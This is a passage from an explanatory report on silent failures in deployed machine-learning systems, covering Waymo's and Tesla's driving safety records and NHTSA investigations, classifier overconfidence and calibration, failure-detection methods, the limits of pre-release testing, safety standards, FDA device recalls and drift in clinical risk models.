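Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in similar places. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives the company's figures from around the time of the school bus recall: 80% fewer injury crashes, 91% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Rivers cites a newer figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

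The company made these comparisons itself, and the results depend on the human crash rate used as the benchmark. Police records miss many minor crashes, so researchers have to estimate the true human rate. Robotaxis also drive different routes from the average car. These problems could change the percentages, but they are unlikely to explain such a large gap in serious crashes, which are more likely to be reported.

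Outside evidence points in the same direction. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, writing for Ars Technica in March 2025, concluded from Waymo's reports on its most serious recent crashes that other drivers had caused most of them. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), a study the insurer Swiss Re worked on with Waymo, found two liability claims for bodily injury over 25.3 million driverless miles, when about 26 would have been expected from human drivers. The study wasn't fully independent because Waymo took part, but liability claims come from people outside the company, so Waymo couldn't lower the count by failing to notice a crash.

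Driverless cars can have a good average safety record and still be involved in serious accidents. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations.

### How can few crashes and repeated violations both be true?

A violation leads to a crash only if someone or something is in the way and nobody avoids the collision. A car that illegally passes a school bus when no child is crossing adds nothing to the crash record. Even when a child is crossing, the car may detect the child and brake. The crash rate therefore depends on luck and on safeguards such as braking, as well as on how often the car breaks the rule.

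Measuring violations per mile also makes them look negligible when they can only happen in rare situations. In the nine weeks when the faulty school bus software was in wide use, Waymo's cars drove about 18 million miles, and the company tied 12 citations to the fault. That is one citation per 1.5 million miles, more than most people drive in a lifetime, but most of those miles had no school bus in them. If a car met a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles, there were 3,600 encounters, and one in 300 led to a citation. If it met one every 50,000 miles, one in 30 did. Waymo has not published the number of encounters, and the citations undercount the violations.

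Waymo's advantage over human drivers may come mostly from common situations. Its spokesperson credits the technology with reducing crashes that result from "human impairment, distraction, or error". Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over some distance, one of them in a construction zone, and driverless cars would have 20, three of them in construction zones. The driverless cars would have 80% fewer injury crashes overall but three times as many in construction zones. These figures are invented, and Waymo's reported incursions have caused no injuries. But an overall percentage can hide a higher risk in construction zones, just as the pneumothorax model's average hid its poor results for patients without chest drains.

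Errors also repeat across a fleet in a way that human errors don't, because the cars share software. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may read it correctly, but on 18 May seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes in one region. Shared software also makes repair faster. After the school bus fault, Waymo updated 3,067 cars in 12 days, which is faster than any road safety campaign could change the habits of as many human drivers.

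The crash record also describes past driving, which combines many software versions and was largely on city streets. Public freeway rides began only in November 2025. A single update introduced the school bus fault after the fleet had already driven 100 million miles, so the record from before that update could not have revealed it.

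## Can a model tell when it is out of its depth?

Many silent failures would become visible if the software warned people whenever it received a case it could not handle. Most classifiers already attach a probability to each answer, and a low probability can serve as a warning. But the probability can be close to 100% even for an input unlike anything in the training data.

### Why is the model so sure?

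A classifier computes a score for each of its categories, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. If a skin-lesion classifier has only the categories "benign" and "malignant", it must divide 100% between them even when given a photograph of a carpet, because it has no category for "neither".

With two categories, the conversion is:

p(benign) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Here z is the benign score minus the malignant score. For example, an invented classifier uses only the brightness of the lesion. All its training photographs had a brightness between 0 and 20, and it learned that z = 0.5 × (brightness − 10). It gives a lesion with a brightness of 14 a z of 2, or an 88% chance of being benign. An overexposed photograph of a melanoma has a brightness of 40, so z = 15 and the classifier gives it a chance of being benign above 99.9999%. The formula depends only on which side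 of the boundary between the two categories the input is on and how far away it is, not on whether the training data included similar photographs.

Real networks use far more inputs, but in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved that a common type behaves in much the same way. As an input moves farther from the training data in almost any direction, the network's confidence approaches 100%. Pixels have a maximum brightness, which limits how far an image can move, so the proof doesn't settle what happens with ordinary images. In practice, networks are also highly confident about many unfamiliar images, though less so on average than about familiar ones.

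Training also contributes to overconfidence. The loss keeps falling as a network becomes more confident about examples it already gets right, so its confidence can keep rising after its accuracy stops improving.

### Correcting the probabilities

The easiest remedy is recalibration. In the common version, called temperature scaling, developers run the finished model on labelled cases it did not train on. They then divide every raw score z by a single number, T, chosen so that the resulting probabilities fit the outcomes as closely as possible. If T is 2, a z of 3 becomes 1.5, and a stated probability of 95% drops to 82%.

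After this correction, the model's probabilities should be closer to the observed frequencies on new cases like those used to choose T. The correction doesn't make the model better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With two categories, it leaves the cases in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. It also does little for the overexposed melanoma, which the model still gives a 99.9% probability of being benign.

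*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) tested how changes in the data affect calibration. Models that were well calibrated on familiar data became less so as the researchers distorted the images more severely, and temperature scaling did not prevent this.

Ensembles held up best in those tests. An ensemble is a group of models, often about five, trained on the same task from different random starting points. Suppose five models put the chance that a lesion is benign at 99%, 97%, 95%, 60% and 30%. The average is 76%, and the wide spread is a warning that a clinician would miss by relying on any one of the first three models.

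However, the models in an ensemble won't always disagree on unfamiliar images. The training data push all five models towards the same answers on familiar images, but their answers on unfamiliar ones may differ only by chance. If they all learned the same shortcut, they will agree on the wrong answer. Five models that look for chest drains to detect a pneumothorax could all confidently clear a patient who has a pneumothorax but no drain.

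### Looking for unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to check the input instead of the answer. A typical detector measures how far the network's internal representation of an image, a list of numbers, is from those of the nearest training images. If the distance is above a threshold, the software warns the user or gives no answer.

Developers often set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags 5% of familiar images, a rate they can check on data they already have. It is harder to establish what share of unfamiliar images the detector will catch, because developers don't know what those images will look like.

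In a hypothetical set of 10,000 scans, 100 are unfamiliar to the model. A detector that catches 80 of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest produces 575 warnings, of which only about 14% concern unfamiliar scans. It misses the other 20 unfamiliar scans, and staff may soon stop reading its warnings because most are false alarms.

An unfamiliar input is also an imperfect sign that the model is wrong. A new scanner may make every image look slightly different without affecting the diagnosis, and a detector would flag those images anyway. A subtle hip fracture can look like the normal hips in the training data, so the detector would pass the image even though the model missed the fracture. The detector also checks one image at a time, unlike the methods hospitals use to track gradual changes across all their data.

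### Handing uncertain cases to a person

Software can use any of these warnings to decide which cases to pass to a person, which researchers call deferral. Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong. If the 200 scans with the highest uncertainty include 60 of those errors, deferring them leaves 40 errors in 800 scans. The model's error rate falls from 10% to 5%.

With enough labelled cases, developers can choose a threshold that will probably hold the error rate among the cases the model keeps below a chosen limit, provided that future cases resemble the labelled ones. They cannot promise that a person will get the deferred cases right, since many are hard for people too. The model's 40 remaining errors are the ones it made with the highest confidence, and if the hospital uses deferral to save staff time, staff may never check them.

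Deferral can still give better results than either the model or the clinicians alone. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) used past cases to learn when to rely on the model and when to rely on the usual readers. On records from UK breast screening, where two people read each image and a third settles disagreements, their method would have cut false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. Because the study used old records, it could not test how readers would behave once they knew the software was choosing their cases.

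### What does a 90% guarantee promise?

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. For a 90% guarantee with 99 labelled cases that the model did not train on, the steps are:

1. For each case, subtract the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis from 1. The result is large when the model found the truth surprising.
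2. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose result would be 0.85 or less, meaning every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives a lesion a 70% chance of being a mole, 20% of being a melanoma and 10% of being a harmless keratosis, the prediction set is "mole or melanoma".

The guarantee comes from counting ranks. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, their result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model will produce lists too long to be useful.

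The promise is an average over patients. Suppose the set contains the true diagnosis for 92% of patients in a group that makes up 95% of the population, and for 52% of everyone else:

(0.95 × 92%) + (0.05 × 52%) = 90%

Among 1,000 patients, the sets miss the correct answer for 76 of the 950 in the large group and 24 of the 50 in the small one. They include it for the stated 90% of patients overall, but for only 52% of the small group. A doctor who sees "90%" on the screen cannot tell which group the patient belongs to.

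Developers can calculate a separate threshold for the small group, but only if the records identify it and include enough of its members. With fewer than nine labelled cases from the group, the method can guarantee a 90% chance of including the correct diagnosis only by listing every diagnosis. Statisticians have also proved that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 90% for every possible kind of patient unless its lists become uselessly long.

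The guarantee also no longer holds when the population changes. For the overexposed image of a melanoma, the software would return a set containing only "benign", which looks like the most decisive answer it can give.

### Do the more elaborate methods beat a plain probability?

Classifiers often cannot detect when they are out of their depth. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2023) compared many published methods on the practical task of separating a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones, using datasets that included wildlife photographs and tissue slides. It reports that the plain probability of the top answer did best overall. Many of the other methods had looked better in earlier papers because researchers had tested them on narrower tasks, such as spotting images from an unrelated dataset.

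Bungert and colleagues made a similar comparison on four medical and biological imaging tasks, with several kinds of distribution shift, and found that even the best methods did not reliably prevent silent failures.

Results differ when the software has to draw an outline, for example around a tumour. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2025) tested ways of finding bad outlines in five public collections of 3D scans (*Comparative benchmarking of failure detection methods in medical image segmentation*). The best method was to have several models each draw the outline and measure how much their outlines overlapped. A plain probability for each point in the scan is less useful, because there are millions of them to combine into one judgement about the whole outline.

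How well a detector recognizes unfamiliar images depends heavily on the setting. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets and found that results from everyday photographs did not carry over to medical images. A hospital therefore cannot choose a detector by its rank on a general benchmark.

In driving, specialised methods clearly beat plain probabilities at finding strange objects on or near the road. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) set each method to find 95% of the pixels belonging to such objects, then measured the share of ordinary pixels it wrongly flagged. Plain probabilities flagged about 72%. A network also trained to give uncertain predictions on pictures of unrelated objects flagged about 15%. Later methods flag less than 5%, but the benchmark is small, and people chose its objects because they looked out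 of place. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well these methods would detect a familiar object hidden by glare.

### Tesla's detector for degraded cameras

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a supervised driving system that relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system meant to detect when the cameras' view has degraded and warn the driver. The US regulator has been investigating for two years whether this system works as intended.

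NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 on 17 October 2024, after Tesla reported four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian, according to Fortune (2024). On 18 March 2026 the agency closed that evaluation and opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, which is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*, 2026).

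The closing notice, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), describes nine crashes, one with a death and another with an injury. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. At 60 mph a car travels 88 feet per second, so a warning one second before impact leaves too little room to stop. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

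Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted a report on the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla did not say the update would have prevented those three, and it gave no estimate for the other six. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

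The new analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and both versions of the detector. NHTSA also lists six more recent incidents for review in the opening notice.

The count of nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles can't give a failure rate, because nobody has published how often these cars drive into glare or fog with FSD on. The count may also be too low, since Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026) reports that Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the March decision.

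### What does NHTSA want to know?

On 2 July NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. Its letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for stepping in.

In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. In several requests, NHTSA asks for the reasons and for any tests of whether drivers still noticed the alert. A driver watching the road could easily miss a silent yellow message, and so might not learn of a problem even when the system detects it correctly.

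NHTSA also asked Tesla for counts of the detector's true and false detections, the number of fog, glare and dust examples in its training and test data, and a list of conditions it cannot recognise. The agency asked which changes since April 2023 had reduced false detections and the needless braking they cause, and whether those changes led to more misses. Tesla can reduce false detections by raising the detector's threshold, but, as with the sepsis alert, the detector will then miss some cases it should flag.

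### Tesla's position

Fortune reports that Tesla has repeatedly said that FSD cannot drive the car by itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. On this view, the driver is the safeguard when the cameras can't see, even if no alert appears.

In its letter, NHTSA contrasts that position with 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk. Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video about FSD's problems in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA asked Tesla whether each statement implies more capability than the system has.

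Tesla also says it has improved the cameras. On an earnings call in April 2025, it described a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates degradation from glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the test results and asked which cars and software versions have the capability. Even if it works as Tesla describes, it may help less with thick dust or fog, which can block or scatter the light from a car ahead before it reaches the camera.

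Musk has cited safety in defending Tesla's decision to drop radar. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes his explanation that vision had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier. In messages to Electrek, he conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed when Tesla made the choice, which Electrek's editor disputes.

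One of the documents Tesla gave NHTSA is called "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system, and has asked for the test records and internal messages behind it. Electrek concludes that the document almost certainly shows radar catching things that cameras miss, but its contents are not public, and the title is weak evidence for that conclusion.

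Much of Tesla's other evidence is also confidential. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one of the company's answers has no public version. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla asks the agency to withhold data on eight incidents because competitors could learn how its software works. That may be a fair commercial concern, but the confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking the estimate of three crashes in nine.

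Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August. A week before, it asked for more time on eight of the 24 requests, including those for crash-by-crash data and the radar document. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those eight to 23 September. The answers about the detector's error counts and the missing chime were still due in August. The investigation was open when NHTSA granted the extension, and the agency had not decided whether the cars have a safety defect.

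### When the monitor fails with the model

Engineers often justify a monitor by multiplying its failure rate by the model's, which is valid only if the two failures are unrelated. Suppose a driving model misses a stopped car in one of every 1,000 encounters, and its monitor fails to warn in one of every 100. If the failures are unrelated, both happen once in 100,000 encounters. But if glare causes all of the misses and the monitor fails to warn in half of them, both fail once in 2,000 encounters, which is 50 times as often.

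Tesla's detector and driving software depend on the same cameras. The detector can still be useful, because a camera can register that a scene is foggy without seeing the car inside the fog. But a washed-out patch of road may look like a bright, empty one, in which case the image shows neither the obstacle nor any sign that a warning is needed.

A monitor with its own sensors can still miss the conditions that mislead the model if both learned from the same data. If nobody labelled hazy scenes as degraded, both may treat haze as normal. A detector built on a medical classifier's internal features has a similar weakness, because the classifier may have discarded the detail that made an image unusual.

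A monitor that uses different evidence from the model would be more likely to fail at different times. Radar can measure the distance to a car through fog that a camera can't see through, and a blood test can contradict a risk score based on vital signs. But the two sources will sometimes disagree when the model is right. If radar reports an obstacle under a bridge and the cameras show a clear road, the software has to choose between them, and a wrong choice means a needless stop or a crash. Such conflicts are Musk's strongest argument against ordinary radar, although the software could at least warn the driver when they occur.

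Even an independent monitor of this kind would have missed Waymo's school bus fault, which lay in how the software set priorities. The scene was familiar and easy to see, so a detector designed to flag poor visibility or strange objects would not have triggered.

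## Why do tests before release miss these failures?

A system can pass a long test without a single failure and still have a serious fault. The simplest reason is that the fault is rare. Suppose a system fails in a share p of trials, independently each time. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the p at which this chance drops to 5%:

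(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is very close to e^(−pn), so pn = −ln(0.05), which is almost exactly 3:

p = 3 ÷ n

Under the rule of three, n trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. An image-reading model that finds all 100 cancers in a test could still miss up to 3% of cancers in use.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applies this reasoning to road deaths. US traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars' death rate matched that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Police-reported injuries are more common,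 at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate was no higher.

A test of 100,000 miles has a 90% chance of missing a fault that occurs once per million miles (e^(−0.1) = 0.90). A fleet that drives two million miles a week, NHTSA's figure for Waymo in October 2025, will encounter that fault about twice a week.

The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only one in ten, the upper limit becomes ten times as high, so 3 million miles without an observed failure give the same limit as 300,000 would with perfect detection. A test that counts only collisions misses any error that happens not to cause one.

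### Why doesn't held-back data reveal the problem?

Held-back data from the same hospital cannot expose a shortcut such as the metal markers on X-rays, because the shortcut works there too. In such cases, the data favour the wrong feature. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a different problem, underspecification, in which the data don't favour any one of several very different models.

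An invented risk model shows how this happens:

risk = a × (fast breathing) + b × (on oxygen)

Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of deterioration as a × (breathing fast) + b × (given oxygen), where each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no. At the hospital that supplied the data, nurses gave oxygen to every patient who was breathing fast and to nobody else. Of those patients, 80% deteriorated, and no others did. The two inputs are always equal in these records, so any a and b that add up to 0.8 fit them equally well.

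Training starts from random values of a and b. Because the two inputs are always equal, each step changes a and b by the same amount. A run that starts with a = 0.5 and b = −0.1 ends with a = 0.7 and b = 0.1. A run that starts with those values swapped ends with a = 0.1 and b = 0.7. The two models give identical answers for every patient at that hospital. At another hospital, where nurses wait for a doctor to order oxygen, a patient who is breathing fast without it gets a risk of 70% from one model and 10% from the other.

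D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in full-scale systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and patient records. They trained each system repeatedly, changing only details such as the random starting point, and got models with nearly equal scores on data held back from training. They then ran stress tests, which probe a particular behaviour by scoring subgroups separately, by using data from a different source or by altering one detail of an input. The models' results on these tests differed in every application. If the training data alone caused the failures, models trained in the same way should have failed alike.

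A stress test reveals a failure only if somebody thinks to test the condition that causes it. For the oxygen model, developers would have to try patients who breathe fast but are not receiving oxygen, and their records contain none. In driving, *Fail2Drive* (2026) creates such cases in simulation. It pairs a familiar route with an altered version at the same place and with the same traffic, so any drop in performance must come from the alteration.

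### What can each kind of driving test show?

Simulation lets engineers repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times without risking anyone. But it relies on models of the road, the traffic, the sensors and the car, and any of these can be wrong. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of this problem. Engineers become overconfident if the simulator is easier than reality, and they look for faults the real car doesn't have if it adds unrealistic difficulties. A simulated street can also look convincing and still make the software brake at a different moment than it would on a real one. Yet only 61 of the studies report more than one type of measurement, such as how closely the sensor data match reality and how the car then behaves.

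Simulation can give developers false confidence. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026), it predicted about two-thirds of the disturbances that made a physical robot fail. Another 28 looked harmless in simulation but sent the robot out of bounds. These results may not apply to cars, whose developers rarely publish comparable ones.

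For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one expert at each of nine companies that develop or test automated driving. The experts said that a simulator can be good enough to test how a car plans its path but unsuitable for testing what it detects, because shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour are hard to reproduce. One added that a model may behave differently after engineers convert and compress it to run on the car's computer. A test of the original model would miss that change.

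Companies often test with a catalogue of scenarios, such as another car cutting in, each with settings for conditions like speed, distance and light. Six settings with ten values each would produce a million tests for one scenario, so engineers run a sample. If the car passes at 30 mph and at 40 mph, they assume it would pass at 35. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that this assumption does not always hold. They also found no published threshold for what share of possible driving situations a catalogue must cover. The experts in Song and colleagues' study had no reliable way to decide this either, and two said they relied partly on experience.

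Tests on a closed track use a real car with real sensors and brakes, and the crew can stage events that are rare on public roads. But the track is much simpler than a city street. To repeat a test, the crew must also control every vehicle and dummy precisely, and they cannot reproduce the weather.

In shadow mode, software runs on live data without controlling anything, and engineers compare what it would have done with what the human driver did. This covers ordinary streets and odd situations that nobody would put in a catalogue. But the car follows the driver's path, so the software's steering errors don't build up. If the software tends to steer slightly left, the driver still keeps the car in the middle of the lane, and every new camera image shows a well-placed car. Replaying recorded drives has the same limit. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite research in which tests on fixed recordings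 gave different results about which inputs cause failures than tests where the software's actions affected what happened next. Comparing the software with the driver also misses mistakes that both make, such as overlooking the same half-hidden sign.

Shadow mode is more informative for a clinical risk score. A score that nobody sees can't change a patient's treatment, so the hospital can compare it with the patient's outcome, as Dutta and colleagues did with Epic's sepsis model. The hospital still won't learn how staff would respond to the alerts.

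### How do safety standards treat hazards nobody has thought of?

Older car safety standards deal mainly with broken parts and software bugs. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that arise when everything works as built, for example because the software cannot correctly perceive its surroundings. It describes such hazards as particularly relevant to machine learning.

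The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The goal is to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*). Engineers can test a known hazard, such as low sun behind a traffic light, and change the design or restrict where the car drives.

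They can't write a test for a hazard they have not imagined. For these, according to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard recommends exploring real roads and testing fleets over long periods. Testers drive a representative mix of routes and count every hazardous event, whatever its cause. The distance they need comes from a general form of the rule of three:

distance = −ln(α) ÷ highest acceptable rate

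Here α is the chance that a system exactly at the limit passes by luck. Suppose the limit for needless emergency braking is once per 500,000 miles. At 95% confidence (α = 0.05), the car must drive 1.5 million miles without such an event. The standard's worked example uses 67% confidence, which would cut the distance to about 550,000 miles but give a system at the limit a one-in-three chance of passing. The standard doesn't require a particular confidence level.

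This method can set an upper bound on the total risk from unknown hazards without identifying any of them. It depends on test routes that resemble the roads where customers will drive. The 2022 edition also added a section on monitoring cars after release, partly to check whether the earlier estimate of risk was right.

UL 4600, a standard for products that operate without human supervision, calls for a safety case from the developer. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The developer has to explain how its test results support that claim, which makes weak steps in the argument easier to find. For example, a claim that a car is safe near roadworks might depend on the assumption that it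 recognises 99.9% of lane closures.

The standard also requires safety performance indicators, measurements from the fleet used to check whether such assumptions still hold. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that a company can use them to detect a weakness and update its cars before anyone is hurt. This works only for things the company measures, so if nobody records the closures a car fails to recognise, the indicator will not show the problem.

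According to The Robot Report, UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no benchmarks for road testing. Two companies could therefore both satisfy it while accepting different levels of risk.

### Why does every update reopen the question?

Test results describe the version of the software that engineers tested. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes can alter a system's behaviour so much that earlier evidence no longer represents it. A software update introduced Waymo's school bus fault.

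Suppose a company releases new software every six weeks and its fleet drives two million miles a week, so each version covers 12 million miles. If a certain kind of failure never occurs in those miles, the rule of three shows only that it happens less than once per 4 million miles, and by then the next release has replaced that version. Retraining adds to the uncertainty, because a new random starting point can change what a model does in unfamiliar situations while its test score stays the same.

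Some earlier evidence should still count after an update, since most of the system may not have changed. Engineers commonly replay recorded drives through the new software. Betschinske and colleagues accept that this can replace a new road test if the sensors and other hardware stay the same and the company has shown that the replay is accurate. Replay can show that the software still handles situations in the recordings, but not how it handles new ones.

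Companies can also release an update gradually. One engineer told Song and colleagues about staggered releases, each with a mileage target. This limits the harm a bad update can do, but the company also learns less because fewer cars run the update. If 5% of a fleet driving two million miles a week gets the update, those cars drive 100,000 miles in the first week. A new fault that occurs once per million miles would have a 90% chance of not appearing that week.

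### What do regulators see before a medical device goes on sale?

In the United States, nearly all medical devices that use AI reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows FDA that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that this process does not require prospective testing (trying the device on new patients as they arrive). Some manufacturers test on stored patient data instead, and FDA's public summaries of other devices mention no clinical validation. Stored data can come from the same sources as the training data, and can't show how clinicians will use the device's output.

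Lee and colleagues matched 950 devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that 60 (6.3%) had been recalled. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for those with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. For example, if 4% of devices with reported validation had been recalled, this ratio would mean a recall rate of about 10% for the others.

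Of 182 recall events, 43% occurred within a year of clearance, about double the rate that earlier research found for all 510(k) devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the 182. But the study counts each recall number for each device separately, and the recalled devices averaged three events each, so a few products with many recalls could have a large effect on these figures.

The link between missing validation and recalls doesn't prove that validation would have prevented the recalls, because a manufacturer that skips clinical testing may also be less careful in other ways. Some devices may have had tests that aren't in the public summaries. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

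Recalls are also an imperfect measure of failure, because someone has to find the fault first. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure may lead to rushed launches. These companies' products may also have more users, who find more faults. The study leaves out faults that a manufacturer fixed with an ordinary software update.

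Lee and colleagues propose requiring prospective tests, or clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. Their results give only limited support for preferring prospective tests to tests on stored data. Recalled devices averaged 2.0 recalls if they had been tested prospectively, 1.9 if they had been tested on stored data, and 3.4 if no validation was reported. Prospective tests can still reveal problems that never lead to a recall, such as staff ignoring a correct result.

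### Will better simulation or more data close the gap?

Simulators have improved a great deal recently. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes one built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes. It produces camera and lidar data for events that are almost impossible to record in large numbers, such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics that older simulators are limited by the data a company collects on the road, while the new one can explore situations that Waymo's fleet has never observed. If the generated data are realistic enough, engineers can run a once-in-a-million-miles event as often as they like.

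Engineers still have to choose which events to simulate and recognise wrong responses. Two months after Waymo announced the simulator, its cars drove into closed construction zones in Phoenix, and similar incidents followed in the autumn despite a software fix. Waymo has not said whether it had simulated such closures, so it is unclear whether the simulator was inaccurate or nobody had run the right test.

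Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce road testing, including simulation, replay and scenario catalogues, and concluded that none could fully replace it. Their study is older than Waymo's simulator, and a supplier of driving systems funded it. In more recent interviews by Song and colleagues, the experts expected simulators like Waymo's to narrow the gap between simulation and reality but not to remove it. Seven of the nine experts were existing contacts of the researchers, so experts at other companies may be more optimistic.

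More data will also help with some failures. We can learn a lot about injuries from a few million miles of driving, and a large fleet soon encounters faults that a small test would miss. But the two versions of the oxygen model would still score the same on a million more patients from the first hospital, while a few dozen patients from a hospital where nurses wait for a doctor's order could be enough to show a difference.

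## How do clinical models get worse after installation, and can hospitals see it?

A hospital model usually stays the same after installation, but the patients, treatments, scanners and databases around it keep changing. Researchers use "drift" for both these changes and the loss of accuracy they can cause. Drift is usually silent because the software still returns a believable risk estimate.

### What changes?

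The patients may change, even when the hospitals and the disease stay the same. *Assessment of the Performance Consistency of an Adverse Outcome Prediction Tool* applied an existing COVID-19 model to 2,892 later admissions at the six hospitals that had supplied the earlier admissions. Most performance measures fell only modestly, but positive predictive value fell much more, probably because far fewer patients died or needed a ventilator. The model also ranked younger patients less accurately than others.

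Medical practice can change too. The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses a score that estimates a veteran's risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, followed the score from 2016 to 2021, with more than five million veterans in each year. Little changed before the pandemic. Then patterns of office visits, remote appointments and hospital stays shifted, and the share of veterans who died or were hospitalised within 90 days fell from 3.8% at the start of the study to 3.0%. Among veterans in the top tenth of scores, whom the VA treats as high-risk, that share (the positive predictive value) fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, while the AUROC stayed stable.

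Simple arithmetic explains nearly all of that fall. The top tenth is always the same size, however healthy veterans are. At the start, it contained 48% of those who went on to die or enter hospital. If that share had stayed the same while the outcome became rarer, positive predictive value would have been:

48% × 3.0% ÷ 10% = 14.4%

The score therefore still found at-risk veterans about as well as before, but its list included more people who would have been fine. Kolla and colleagues estimate 18,288 extra false positives. The VA also uses the list to check how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care (care that aims to relieve suffering), and this check became less reliable because the list included more lower-risk people.

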